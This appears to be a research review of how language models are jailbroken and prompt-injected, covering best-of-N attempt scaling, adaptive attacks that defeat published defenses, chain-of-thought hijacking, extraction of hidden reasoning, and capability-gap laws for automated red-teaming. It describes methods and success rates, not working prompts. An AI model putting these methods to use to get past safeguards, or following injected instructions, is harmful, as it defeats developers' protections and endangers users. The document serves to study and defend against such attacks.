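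Much of this method's success came from chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The random changes still helped, because sending 500 altered versions of a request worked much more often than sending the original 500 times. Combining the method with many-shot jailbreaking cut the attempts needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

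For many models, the success rate followed a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b).

N is the number of attempts per request, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how fast it falls. When the success rate is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the failure rate, which is the share of requests that no attempt has broken. For example, a success rate of 90% gives 0.105, close to the failure rate of 0.10. The exponent b was similar for many models, but a varied a great deal.

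As with many-shot jailbreaking, a low exponent favors the defender, because the attacker then needs many more attempts when the defender raises the curve. But Hughes and colleagues did not measure how much compute the defender needs to raise the curve. Their power law describes only the attacker's returns, so we can't tell from it who gains when both sides spend more.

Hughes and colleagues predicted final attack success rates from only the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

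### Where does the power law come from?

The power law appears only when researchers average over requests of very different difficulty. For a single request with a fixed chance p of success per attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual HarmBench requests behave this way.

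Two invented requests show the effect. An easy one succeeds on 50% of attempts and a hard one on 1%, so the average chance of success is 25.5%. The last column shows what would happen if both requests had that chance.

| Attempts | Easy request still unbroken | Hard request still unbroken | Average of the two | If both had a 25.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 45.3% | 5.3% |
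| 100 | Almost 0% | 36.6% | 18.3% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 0.004% | 0.002% | Almost 0% |

After ten attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the easy request, so nearly all the remaining failures come from the hard one. If both requests had the average chance of being broken on each attempt, the failure rate would be 5.3% instead of 45.3%.

With only two requests, the decline slows only for a while. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the average falls sharply because attacks on the hard request start to succeed. To keep the decline slow, a benchmark needs a supply of requests that each take more attempts to break than the last.

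Schaeffer and colleagues worked out how large that supply has to be. After N attempts, the attacker has broken most requests whose chance of being broken per attempt is well above 1/N, and few of those whose chance is well below it. The attacker's failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with a chance below 1/N. If the share with a chance below some small x is x^b, the failure rate is about (1/N)^b, or N^(−b), a power law. With b at 0.5, roughly 10% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and roughly 1% after 10,000.

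They proved that this condition is sufficient for a power law and, under mild assumptions, necessary. The condition explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had found, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. Within their budget, attackers had broken the model on every request, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

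The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the requests in the benchmark. A developer could change the exponent by adding harder requests, even if the model stayed the same.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this account into a cheaper test. They fit a distribution of difficulty to 100 attempts per request and use it to predict the result of 1,000:

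failure rate at 1,000 = failure rate at 100 × (100 / 1,000)^b.

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and b is 0.4, about 16% should still be unbroken after 1,000. Predictions like this were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the request did worse than a rival method, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. A developer who allowed each attack only one attempt in testing would prioritize defending against ADV-LLM, even though random changes work better for an attacker who can keep trying.

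### Is there a fixed exponent at all?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that how quickly the failure rate falls with more attempts depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. The rate fell as a power of the number of attempts when the attack was weak or absent, but exponentially with a strong adversarial suffix. To explain this, they suppose that a strong attack gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of success on each attempt, so any request would eventually succeed with enough attempts.

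In their comparison, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model switched to the exponential curve under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model kept the slower one. If this pattern held generally, repeated attempts would help attackers much less against stronger models. But the two models differ in much more than strength, and one pair is very little evidence.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the switch. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts per request on two Qwen2.5 models, the exponent was not stable, rising from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli models the difficulty of requests as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This curve has fewer nearly impossible requests than a power law needs, so the failure rate falls faster and faster.

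Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the limited size of the benchmark. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken all the others, only that one contributes to the failure rate. The failure rate for a single request always follows an exponential curve. The invented pair of requests behaves this way between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli also checked the explanation on random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential phase began later in larger subsets, as expected if the hardest request is responsible.

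This account predicts the data well. Biroli fitted it to 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 answers sampled per version, and extrapolated to 10,000 versions with one answer each. The predicted failure rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other for Feng and colleagues' method. However, the fit used 30,000 answers per request, while Feng and colleagues need only 100 attempts for their forecast.

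The experiments used open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added random noise to a model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the weights. The labels were also poor. When people checked one model's answers that Biroli's main AI judge had flagged, they found only 14% harmful. In contrast, 79% of a stricter judge's flags were correct, and with its labels the new account still predicted better.

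The earlier results from Hughes and colleagues also suggest that the exponent rises with the number of attempts. As one would expect in that case, their curve for GPT-4o bent slightly downward, and their power-law forecasts were too low where the final success rate was high. Whoever is right about the curve's exact shape, a developer who extrapolates a power law from a small test may underestimate how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

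Biroli's model also implies that a wide spread of difficulty makes a language model weaker against a few attempts but stronger against a very large number of attempts. Two language models could therefore swap places in a robustness ranking when the tester raises the budget, as the two attacks did.

### Defenses that had only met weak attackers

Repeating a fixed method is a fairly weak strategy because the attacker learns nothing about the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attacks, which change to counter the defense they face. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

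For their automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues mostly had a language model propose attacks, scored the results and used the scores to produce better ones. In some cases they updated the attacking model by reinforcement learning, and in others they kept and mutated the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The best automated results included these:

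| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the user's real instructions | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
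| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a hidden task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A developer who saw only those figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

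Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defenses, so the rates can't be used to rank them. They also gave the attacker ample compute and, for the detectors, access to their confidence scores. Their results show that someone can break these defenses, but not how much compute that takes. A defense that adds a day of computing on a cluster of chips might deter many real attackers, even if it would fail by the standards of cryptography. Measuring the attacker's compute, as Ehghaghi and colleagues propose, would distinguish such a defense from a useless one.

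The attack budget has to be large enough, however. Nasr and colleagues note that the original GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find one short suffix. The strongest GCG tests by Howe and colleagues tried only about 16,000 candidates, so some of the robustness they measured may disappear under a full-strength attack.

Adversarial training may still be useful despite these failures. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails because attackers move on to others. In research on image classifiers, only training that searched for new attacks produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Howe and colleagues' training loop also searches for new attacks, which may be why their models withstood a longer GCG search but failed when the attack string moved to the start of the prompt.

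Human attackers' effort is harder to measure in compute. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every one. The comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of people were competing with one algorithm. But a FLOP count leaves out human work, so it can suggest that breaking a model takes a lot of compute when a person with a good idea could do it in a few queries.

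## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Developers do adversarial training before release, when they have to guess which attacks the model will face. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before it answers. Developers can also use compute for defense by letting such a model reason for longer.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. They did not adversarially train the models for the test tasks or tell them what form the attacks would take. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort separately, then measured the attacks' success rate for each combination.

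Most of the tasks had unambiguous rules. In the simplest, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model respond with 42, with the right answer plus one, or with seven times the right answer. Anyone can check whether such an attack worked, so these tests avoid the usual problems with judges.

| Attack | Attacker's effort | Effect of longer reasoning |
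|---|---|---|
| Many-shot examples, arithmetic tasks | Longer prompts | Success fell toward zero at every prompt length |
| AI attacker that learns from its failures, arithmetic tasks | Up to 25 attempts | Success fell |
| Instructions hidden in a web page | More injections | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Soft tokens, arithmetic tasks | More tokens or more optimization | Success fell on nearly every task, but enough tokens still worked |
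| 35 known jailbreaks, harmful requests | Fixed | The worst answers became safer almost steadily |
| AI attacker that rewrites harmful requests | Up to 25 attempts | Little or no improvement |

Soft tokens are lists of numbers that an attacker feeds into the model in place of words and tunes using the model's gradients. Ordinary users can't do this, so soft-token attacks are a harsher test than most products will face.

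These results are the strongest evidence that compute can make a model more robust without adversarial training. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training failed when the attack string moved to the start of the prompt. Here, longer reasoning helped against long prompts, an adaptive attacker and gradient-based search, without anyone having to anticipate these attacks. Longer reasoning also generally improves a model's performance on ordinary tasks, whereas adversarial training can worsen it.

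Longer reasoning didn't always help. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, attacks at first succeeded more often as the model reasoned longer, probably because a model that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's instructions. Adversarial training is done once, but longer reasoning takes extra compute on every query, because the developer doesn't know in advance which ones are attacks.

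Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The attackers targeted OpenAI's real policies on subjects such as extremism and self-harm. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
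| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the attackers' work, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the fall toward zero on arithmetic. The transfer results in the bottom row may exaggerate the benefit. The test for the lowest level included all the prompts that had succeeded against the highest level, but the test for the highest level included none of them. If those prompts were the strongest, the lowest level had the harder test.

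### Why doesn't more thought settle ambiguous cases?

The AI attacker in the last row of the first table usually removed any sign of harmful intent, then asked for general information related to the original request. A model's rules may allow it to answer, even if a judge who compares the answer with the original request counts it as a success for the attacker. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but if the rule doesn't settle a case, the model can't work out by reasoning how its developer would have decided it.

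Suppose the rules are clear for 80% of requests, and longer reasoning cuts the attack success rate on those from 30% to 1%. The rules are unclear for the other 20%, and the judge counts half of those answers as harmful however long the model reasons. The overall success rate falls from 34% to about 11% and then stays there, because the unclear requests contribute 10 percentage points.

Putting harmful requests in the past tense had a similar effect. In the tests by Zaremba and colleagues, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded up to 25% of the time on these requests, compared with under 5% on the originals, and longer reasoning didn't clearly help. In one example, the question was how people had plagiarized academic work without being caught, and the model gave a general account of past methods. The grader marked this answer as help with wrongdoing, but Zaremba and colleagues disagree.

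This explanation is based on reading samples of the answers, and it is convenient for the company that made the models. An outside test partly supports it. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reports that past-tense requests still largely worked on the o1 models with 20 attempts each, but the answers were less informative than those of other models.

### What does the reasoning rely on?

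Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs if it is to respond safely under attack:

- It can tell the parts of its input apart, such as instructions and data.
- Somebody has written rules about what it should do.
- It knows those rules, from training or from the prompt.
- It can apply them to unfamiliar cases.

They argue that reasoning helps with the last of these by giving the model room to recall a rule, compare it with the request and notice a trick. The other three have to come from earlier training or a carefully written prompt. A model described as "without adversarial training" may therefore still have had safety training.

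OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason in this way. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety rules into the prompt and has a model write answers whose reasoning refers to them. It then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the prompts and answers, including the reasoning, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, it improves the reasoning through reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules.

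In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request in ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow. Wei and colleagues had warned that a later model might learn to read the cipher, which would make it easier to attack. The o1 model decoded the request, identified the trick, reviewed the policy and refused. This is one example chosen by the developer, but it shows how reasoning could extend safety training to inputs the training didn't cover.

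Learning to reason about rules doesn't remove what a model learned before. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained six smaller "student" models on reasoning written by seven larger "teacher" models. The students learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, and a larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Many of the harmful requests that had produced an unsafe answer got safe answers in more than half of eight samples.

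Another use of inference compute is to generate several answers and choose among them. Pathmanathan and Huang chose the answer whose internal representation least resembled that of the model before safety training. This cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by about 8% on tests of mathematics and 11% on tests of general knowledge. Attack success rose when they instead chose the answer the model was most confident about.

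Images provide a clearer case of reasoning without the necessary foundation. On photographs altered to fool image models, attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that the model can't apply its rules to an image that it misreads. They asked models to identify the objects in 200 altered photographs, with and without writing out their reasoning:

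| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no adversarial training | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA, light adversarial training | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA, heavy adversarial training | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 27.0% | 27.5% |

The two largest models gained the least, so size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training. They also had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy is much lower. The differences between the three LLaVA models' gains are small for a sample of 200 images.

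McDonald and colleagues found a bigger contrast with a gradient-based attack. They repeated a defensive instruction five times in the prompt, a crude way to use more inference compute. The average number of steps an attack needed rose from 25 to 63 on the most heavily trained model, but only from 6 to 7 on the untrained one.

### What happens when attackers can see the reasoning?

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the reasoning experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets of between 100 and 16,000 tokens. They cut off a model's reasoning and made it answer when it reached the budget, and added a word that prompted it to continue if it finished early. Each model's weights stayed the same across budgets, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning length.

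Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with little reasoning and about 75% with more. Longer reasoning also helped against attempts to extract a secret from the prompt, which the same model resisted about 60% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 80% with the largest. But it made little difference to harmful requests, about 70% of which Qwen3-8B refused whatever its budget.

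Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are ambiguous. Another possible reason is that their injection prompts included an instruction to ignore other instructions, while the harmful requests tested whatever rules the model had learned in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the models had extra safety training and did not clearly improve either.

All those figures are based only on the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the chain of thought instead, they found that longer reasoning made the models less robust. The share of R1-Qwen-14B's chains unaffected by the injected instruction fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to less than 20% with 16,000. For harmful requests, the share of safe chains fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across the models.

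Each extra step gives the model another chance to write something unsafe. If every token has the same independent probability p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token among L follows the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p at one in 10,000, it grows as follows:

| Tokens of reasoning | Chance of at least one unsafe token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
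| 4,000 | 33.0% |
| 16,000 | 79.8% |

Real tokens aren't independent, but a longer chain that continues a shorter one contains everything in the shorter one. The direction of the result was therefore almost guaranteed, and the experiment mainly shows how large the effect can be. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a final answer, because the model can notice a mistake in its reasoning and correct it before answering.

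How much an unsafe reasoning chain matters depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's answer or actions, so a chain that considers the injected instruction and rejects it may do no harm. If the attacker wants a secret or instructions for something dangerous, seeing them in the chain is enough.

Hiding the chain of reasoning only partly protects it. In a competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also use tools while they reason, so an unsafe step may have consequences before there is an answer to check. In a simulation, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model wrote out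 the calls without access to real tools, so the result demonstrates the problem but doesn't estimate its size in products.

### Can attackers control how a model thinks?

An attacker may be able to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues combined 64 many-shot examples with a prompt that discouraged thinking. The prompt made o1-mini reason much less and often raised the attack success rate, but it worked less well on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

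Unusually long reasoning can be a bad sign too. At every level except the lowest, attacks on the o1 models succeeded more often on average in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the models were stuck in unproductive loops, which attackers could learn to cause.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack of that kind, which fills the reasoning with harmless material before the model reaches the harmful request. Fortune (2025) reports that the attack's success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at natural lengths and at least 80% with extended chains. However, when the researchers varied GPT-5-mini's effort setting, the attack worked best at low effort. These results are compatible if the effect of longer reasoning depends on how the model uses the extra tokens. A higher effort setting may give the model more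 room to check its rules, while the attack makes it use that room for harmless material.

### Does switching reasoning on help current models?

Some models let users turn reasoning on or off, which allows a more direct comparison than one between different models. The largest reported benefit comes from Cisco, which sells security products. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, including Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of attacks that adapted over several turns from 88.30% to 43.47%, and that of single prompts from 34.15% to 23.98%. This is a large improvement, but it is a result for one model, and the attacks still worked often.

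*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) offers broader and somewhat more independent evidence. Several of the researchers work at Lakera, another security company, but others work at ETH Zürich and the UK AI Security Institute, and their code is public. They collected 194,331 attacks on simulated AI agents from 947 participants and replayed 210 of the strongest on 34 models. Most models with optional reasoning were harder to attack when it was switched on. The exceptions were two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano. Because the attacks were fixed, the test doesn't show how well reasoning protects a model once attackers adapt to it.

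In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), by contrast, turning reasoning on made prompt injections against Qwen-Flash succeed more often in seven of eight comparisons. In banking tasks, the success rate of one type of injection rose from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the injected task but not at recognizing the attack. Some of the increase may therefore come from competence, as it did in *AgentDojo*.

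Reasoning doesn't always help a model recognize attacks, even when that is its only task. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used Gemini, Claude and GPT models to classify prompts as attacks or ordinary requests. All of them did worse with a small amount of reasoning than with none. Larger reasoning budgets might have given a different result.

A reasoning switch can also change more than the length of the reasoning. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) notes that Qwen3-32B's switch also affects the output format and when the model stops. The paper's results give reason for caution about single comparisons. Against a defense that restricted an agent's access to its memory, attacks succeeded 100% of the time with reasoning off and 0% with it on. But in an earlier run with reasoning off, apparently under the same conditions, none of 40 attacks succeeded.

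### Is it the length, the training or the size?

The experiments by Wu and colleagues give the best evidence that length itself helps, at least when the prompt states the rule and only the final answer counts. Comparisons between models show that length alone explains little of the difference between them. Bazinska and colleagues give the average number of reasoning tokens for 18 models, along with a vulnerability score from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. These are some of the figures:

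| Model, with reasoning on | Average reasoning tokens | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 447 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2,528 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1,548 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3,656 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,986 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 480 | 0.59 |

Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between reasoning tokens and vulnerability is only about 0.1. GPT-5 Nano reasoned the longest but was still easier to attack than the two larger GPT-5 models. With reasoning off, larger models in the same family had no clear advantage. With reasoning on, they resisted attacks slightly better, and most of the improvement was between the tiny models and the next size up. A model may need a certain amount of ability before it can reason usefully about an attack.

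The effect of longer reasoning is harder to separate from the effect of training. OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer innocent requests, but o1 both reasoned for longer and had been trained in the safety rules. Training a model to reason well about other subjects may not help it resist jailbreaks. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct solutions to checkable problems, and a training stage of this kind made Tulu 3 easier to jailbreak.

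## Does the attacker's ability matter as much as the target's?

A developer can make a model harder to attack by letting it reason for longer, but many attackers use a language model to write their attacks, and they can switch to a better one as soon as it comes out. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success depends on the abilities of the attacking and target models. They tested 22 attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs, using 50 harmful requests from HarmBench.

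Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first removed the attacker models' refusals. The attackers then used PAIR and three other conversational methods that imitate human red-teamers.

### Measuring the gap

Panfilov and colleagues used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as its capability. They put the scores on a logit scale before subtracting one from the other:

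logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, because it halves the number of mistakes.

For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the results:

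logit(attack success rate) = k × capability gap + b

Here k is how much the attacker gains from being more capable, and b sets the success rate of an attacker exactly as capable as the target. For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.41 on MMLU-Pro, k was 1.45 and b was −0.43. The fitted line gives these success rates for three attackers:

| Attacker | MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
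|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the target | 0.31 | −0.44 | 26% |
| Equal | 0.41 | 0 | 39% |
| Stronger | 0.62 | 0.85 | 69% |

For the weaker attacker, 1.45 × (−0.44) − 0.43 is about −1.07, and the success rate with that logit is 26%.

### What the 600 pairs showed

More capable models were better attackers. Averaged over the targets, attack success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score.

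Attack success also fell steeply as the target's capability rose past the attacker's, but there was no sudden drop at the point where the two were equal. Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 39% of requests from an equally capable attacker. The fit had an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect, after Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models.

The third result is that scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro predicted attack strength better than scores on the STEM parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasive ability is what matters, and they want developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. That is a reasonable precaution, but answering multiple-choice questions about psychology is a different skill from persuasion. Models that do well in one subject also tend to do well in the others, so it is hard to separate the subjects' effects with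 only 22 attackers.

The first result implies that an unchanged model becomes easier to break as the models available to attack it improve. On the fitted line, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeed 26% of the time when the attacker's ability is 0.31 and 69% of the time when it is 0.62. A developer who tests a model only against the attackers available at its release will underestimate how easy it will be to break two years later. The problem is worse for open-weight models because their developers can't take back the copies that people have downloaded.

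### Is a stronger target safer, or better trained?

The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. Along the line for a single target, only the attacker changes, so differences in safety training between targets can't explain the slope. But using the capability gap assumes that a stronger target has the same effect as a weaker attacker. Testing that assumption requires comparing targets, which differ in safety training as well as capability. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety work, so that work may account for some of the protection attributed to capability in the formula.

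The four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capability predicted, probably because their developer put unusual effort into teaching them to refuse. This suggests that training may have a large effect on robustness. Leaving these models out makes sense if the aim is to describe a typical model, but it also makes the fit look better and removes the clearest exceptions to the link between capability and robustness.

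The formula can roughly convert safety training into an equivalent change in attacker capability. Suppose another target also scores 0.41 and has the same k as Llama 3.1 8B, but heavier safety training lowers its b from −0.43 to −2.43. These values of b are invented. An equally capable attacker would succeed 8% of the time instead of 39%. To get back to 39%, the attacker would have to raise its MMLU-Pro score from 0.41 to about 0.73.

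### It depends on the attack

An earlier comparison found that more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They calculated the rank correlation between that score and how well the models withstood six kinds of attack. They did the same for training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models. A positive correlation means that more capable models, or those with more training compute, were more robust.

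| Attack | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI: reasoning questions chosen because they fooled older models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AdvGLUE: typos, paraphrases and misleading wording | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++: stronger changes of wording | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP: prompts that a language model wrote and refined | −0.43 | −0.23 |
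| GCG: suffixes found with gradients | −0.28 | −0.09 |

The first three attacks try to make a model misunderstand a text, so a model can resist them mostly by understanding text better. Scores on the ordinary tasks behind AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, almost the same as scores on the attacked versions, so the attacks added little to what the ordinary tasks already measured. Jailbreaks, by contrast, mostly test whether a model will refuse a request it understands.

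The negative correlations are weak, and with 26 models, only the correlation for TAP would be unlikely to arise by chance. All three jailbreak tests also used prompts that researchers prepared in advance and reused on every model, so no attacker adapted to the target. Still, the claim that "adversarial robustness improves with capability" could hold for misleading wording but not for jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, which would be easy to do with a robustness score based on typos.

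The capability gap doesn't easily explain these results. If the attacks stay the same and the targets become more capable, the gap shifts in the targets' favor and attacks should succeed less often. Differences in training are the most likely explanation. Ren and colleagues' sample included Llama 2 7B Chat, a low-capability model from an early Llama generation. A few weak but unusually well-defended models could turn a modest positive correlation negative. Among more recent frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness.

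### Will people lose their grip on future models?

Panfilov and colleagues also used their curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do. Models keep improving while people stay much the same, so the capability gap should shift in the models' favor until human attacks rarely work. The forecast treats a human as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898.

The table uses the same formula to show how much the result depends on that number. It takes k and b from Llama 3.1 8B, and so assumes that future models will have the same safety training relative to their capability. It is an illustration, not the published forecast.

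| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Success if humans score 0.80 | Success if humans score 0.898 | Success if humans score 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17% | 39% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 6% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |

Human success falls in every column, but its level varies widely between columns. Most of the fall happens as the target's benchmark score rises from 0.90 to 0.99, where the logit scale magnifies small differences. If a few percent of the benchmark's official answers are wrong, scores in that range no longer measure capability well.

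The human score is doubtful. It matches an estimate of expert performance on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and that estimate assumed a specialist in every subject. No single person would do that well across the whole test, and there is little reason to think the best jailbreakers would come closest. They have practice, they share techniques and they can spend weeks on one model. A person can also use an AI model to help, and the attacker's capability then rises as the available models improve. The forecast therefore applies, at most, to people working alone.

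The curve's assumption about safety training may matter more. The curve describes targets whose developers had trained them to refuse, and it will hold for future models only if that training keeps pace with their capability. Training that makes a model more capable can also weaken its refusals, as the last stage of Tulu 3's training did. Such training could therefore increase b even as the capability gap moved in the model's favor. We can't determine from the formula alone which effect would be larger.

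The forecast also doesn't cover attacks that work without persuasion, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, which relies on a large number of attempts. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports an automated search that succeeded on all 40 open-weight models tested. Larger models took more search rounds to break, with the average rising from about 2 on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 56 on the 32-billion-parameter version. The attacker's MMLU-Pro score matters little in such a search.

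Even among attacks in ordinary language, success doesn't depend only on the attacker's general capability. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that broke much larger models after being trained with reinforcement learning to find attacks, though their benchmark scores implied they had almost no chance. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) reports that ordinary large reasoning models could jailbreak other models, including some of the same generation, when instructed to. This is consistent with the fitted curve, in which an attacker as capable as a typical target has a fair chance against it.

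### Human and automated attackers in 2026

Recent results on prompt injection seem at first to confirm the forecast. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, that human red-teaming may be close to saturation, meaning that it finds few new failures. Human attacks from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted all the recorded human attacks from the same competition.

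However, researchers in these tests replayed attacks that people had written for older models. People with access to the new models would write different attacks, so the low success rates don't measure how well human attackers would do now. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, people got every agent to break its rules in an earlier month-long contest.

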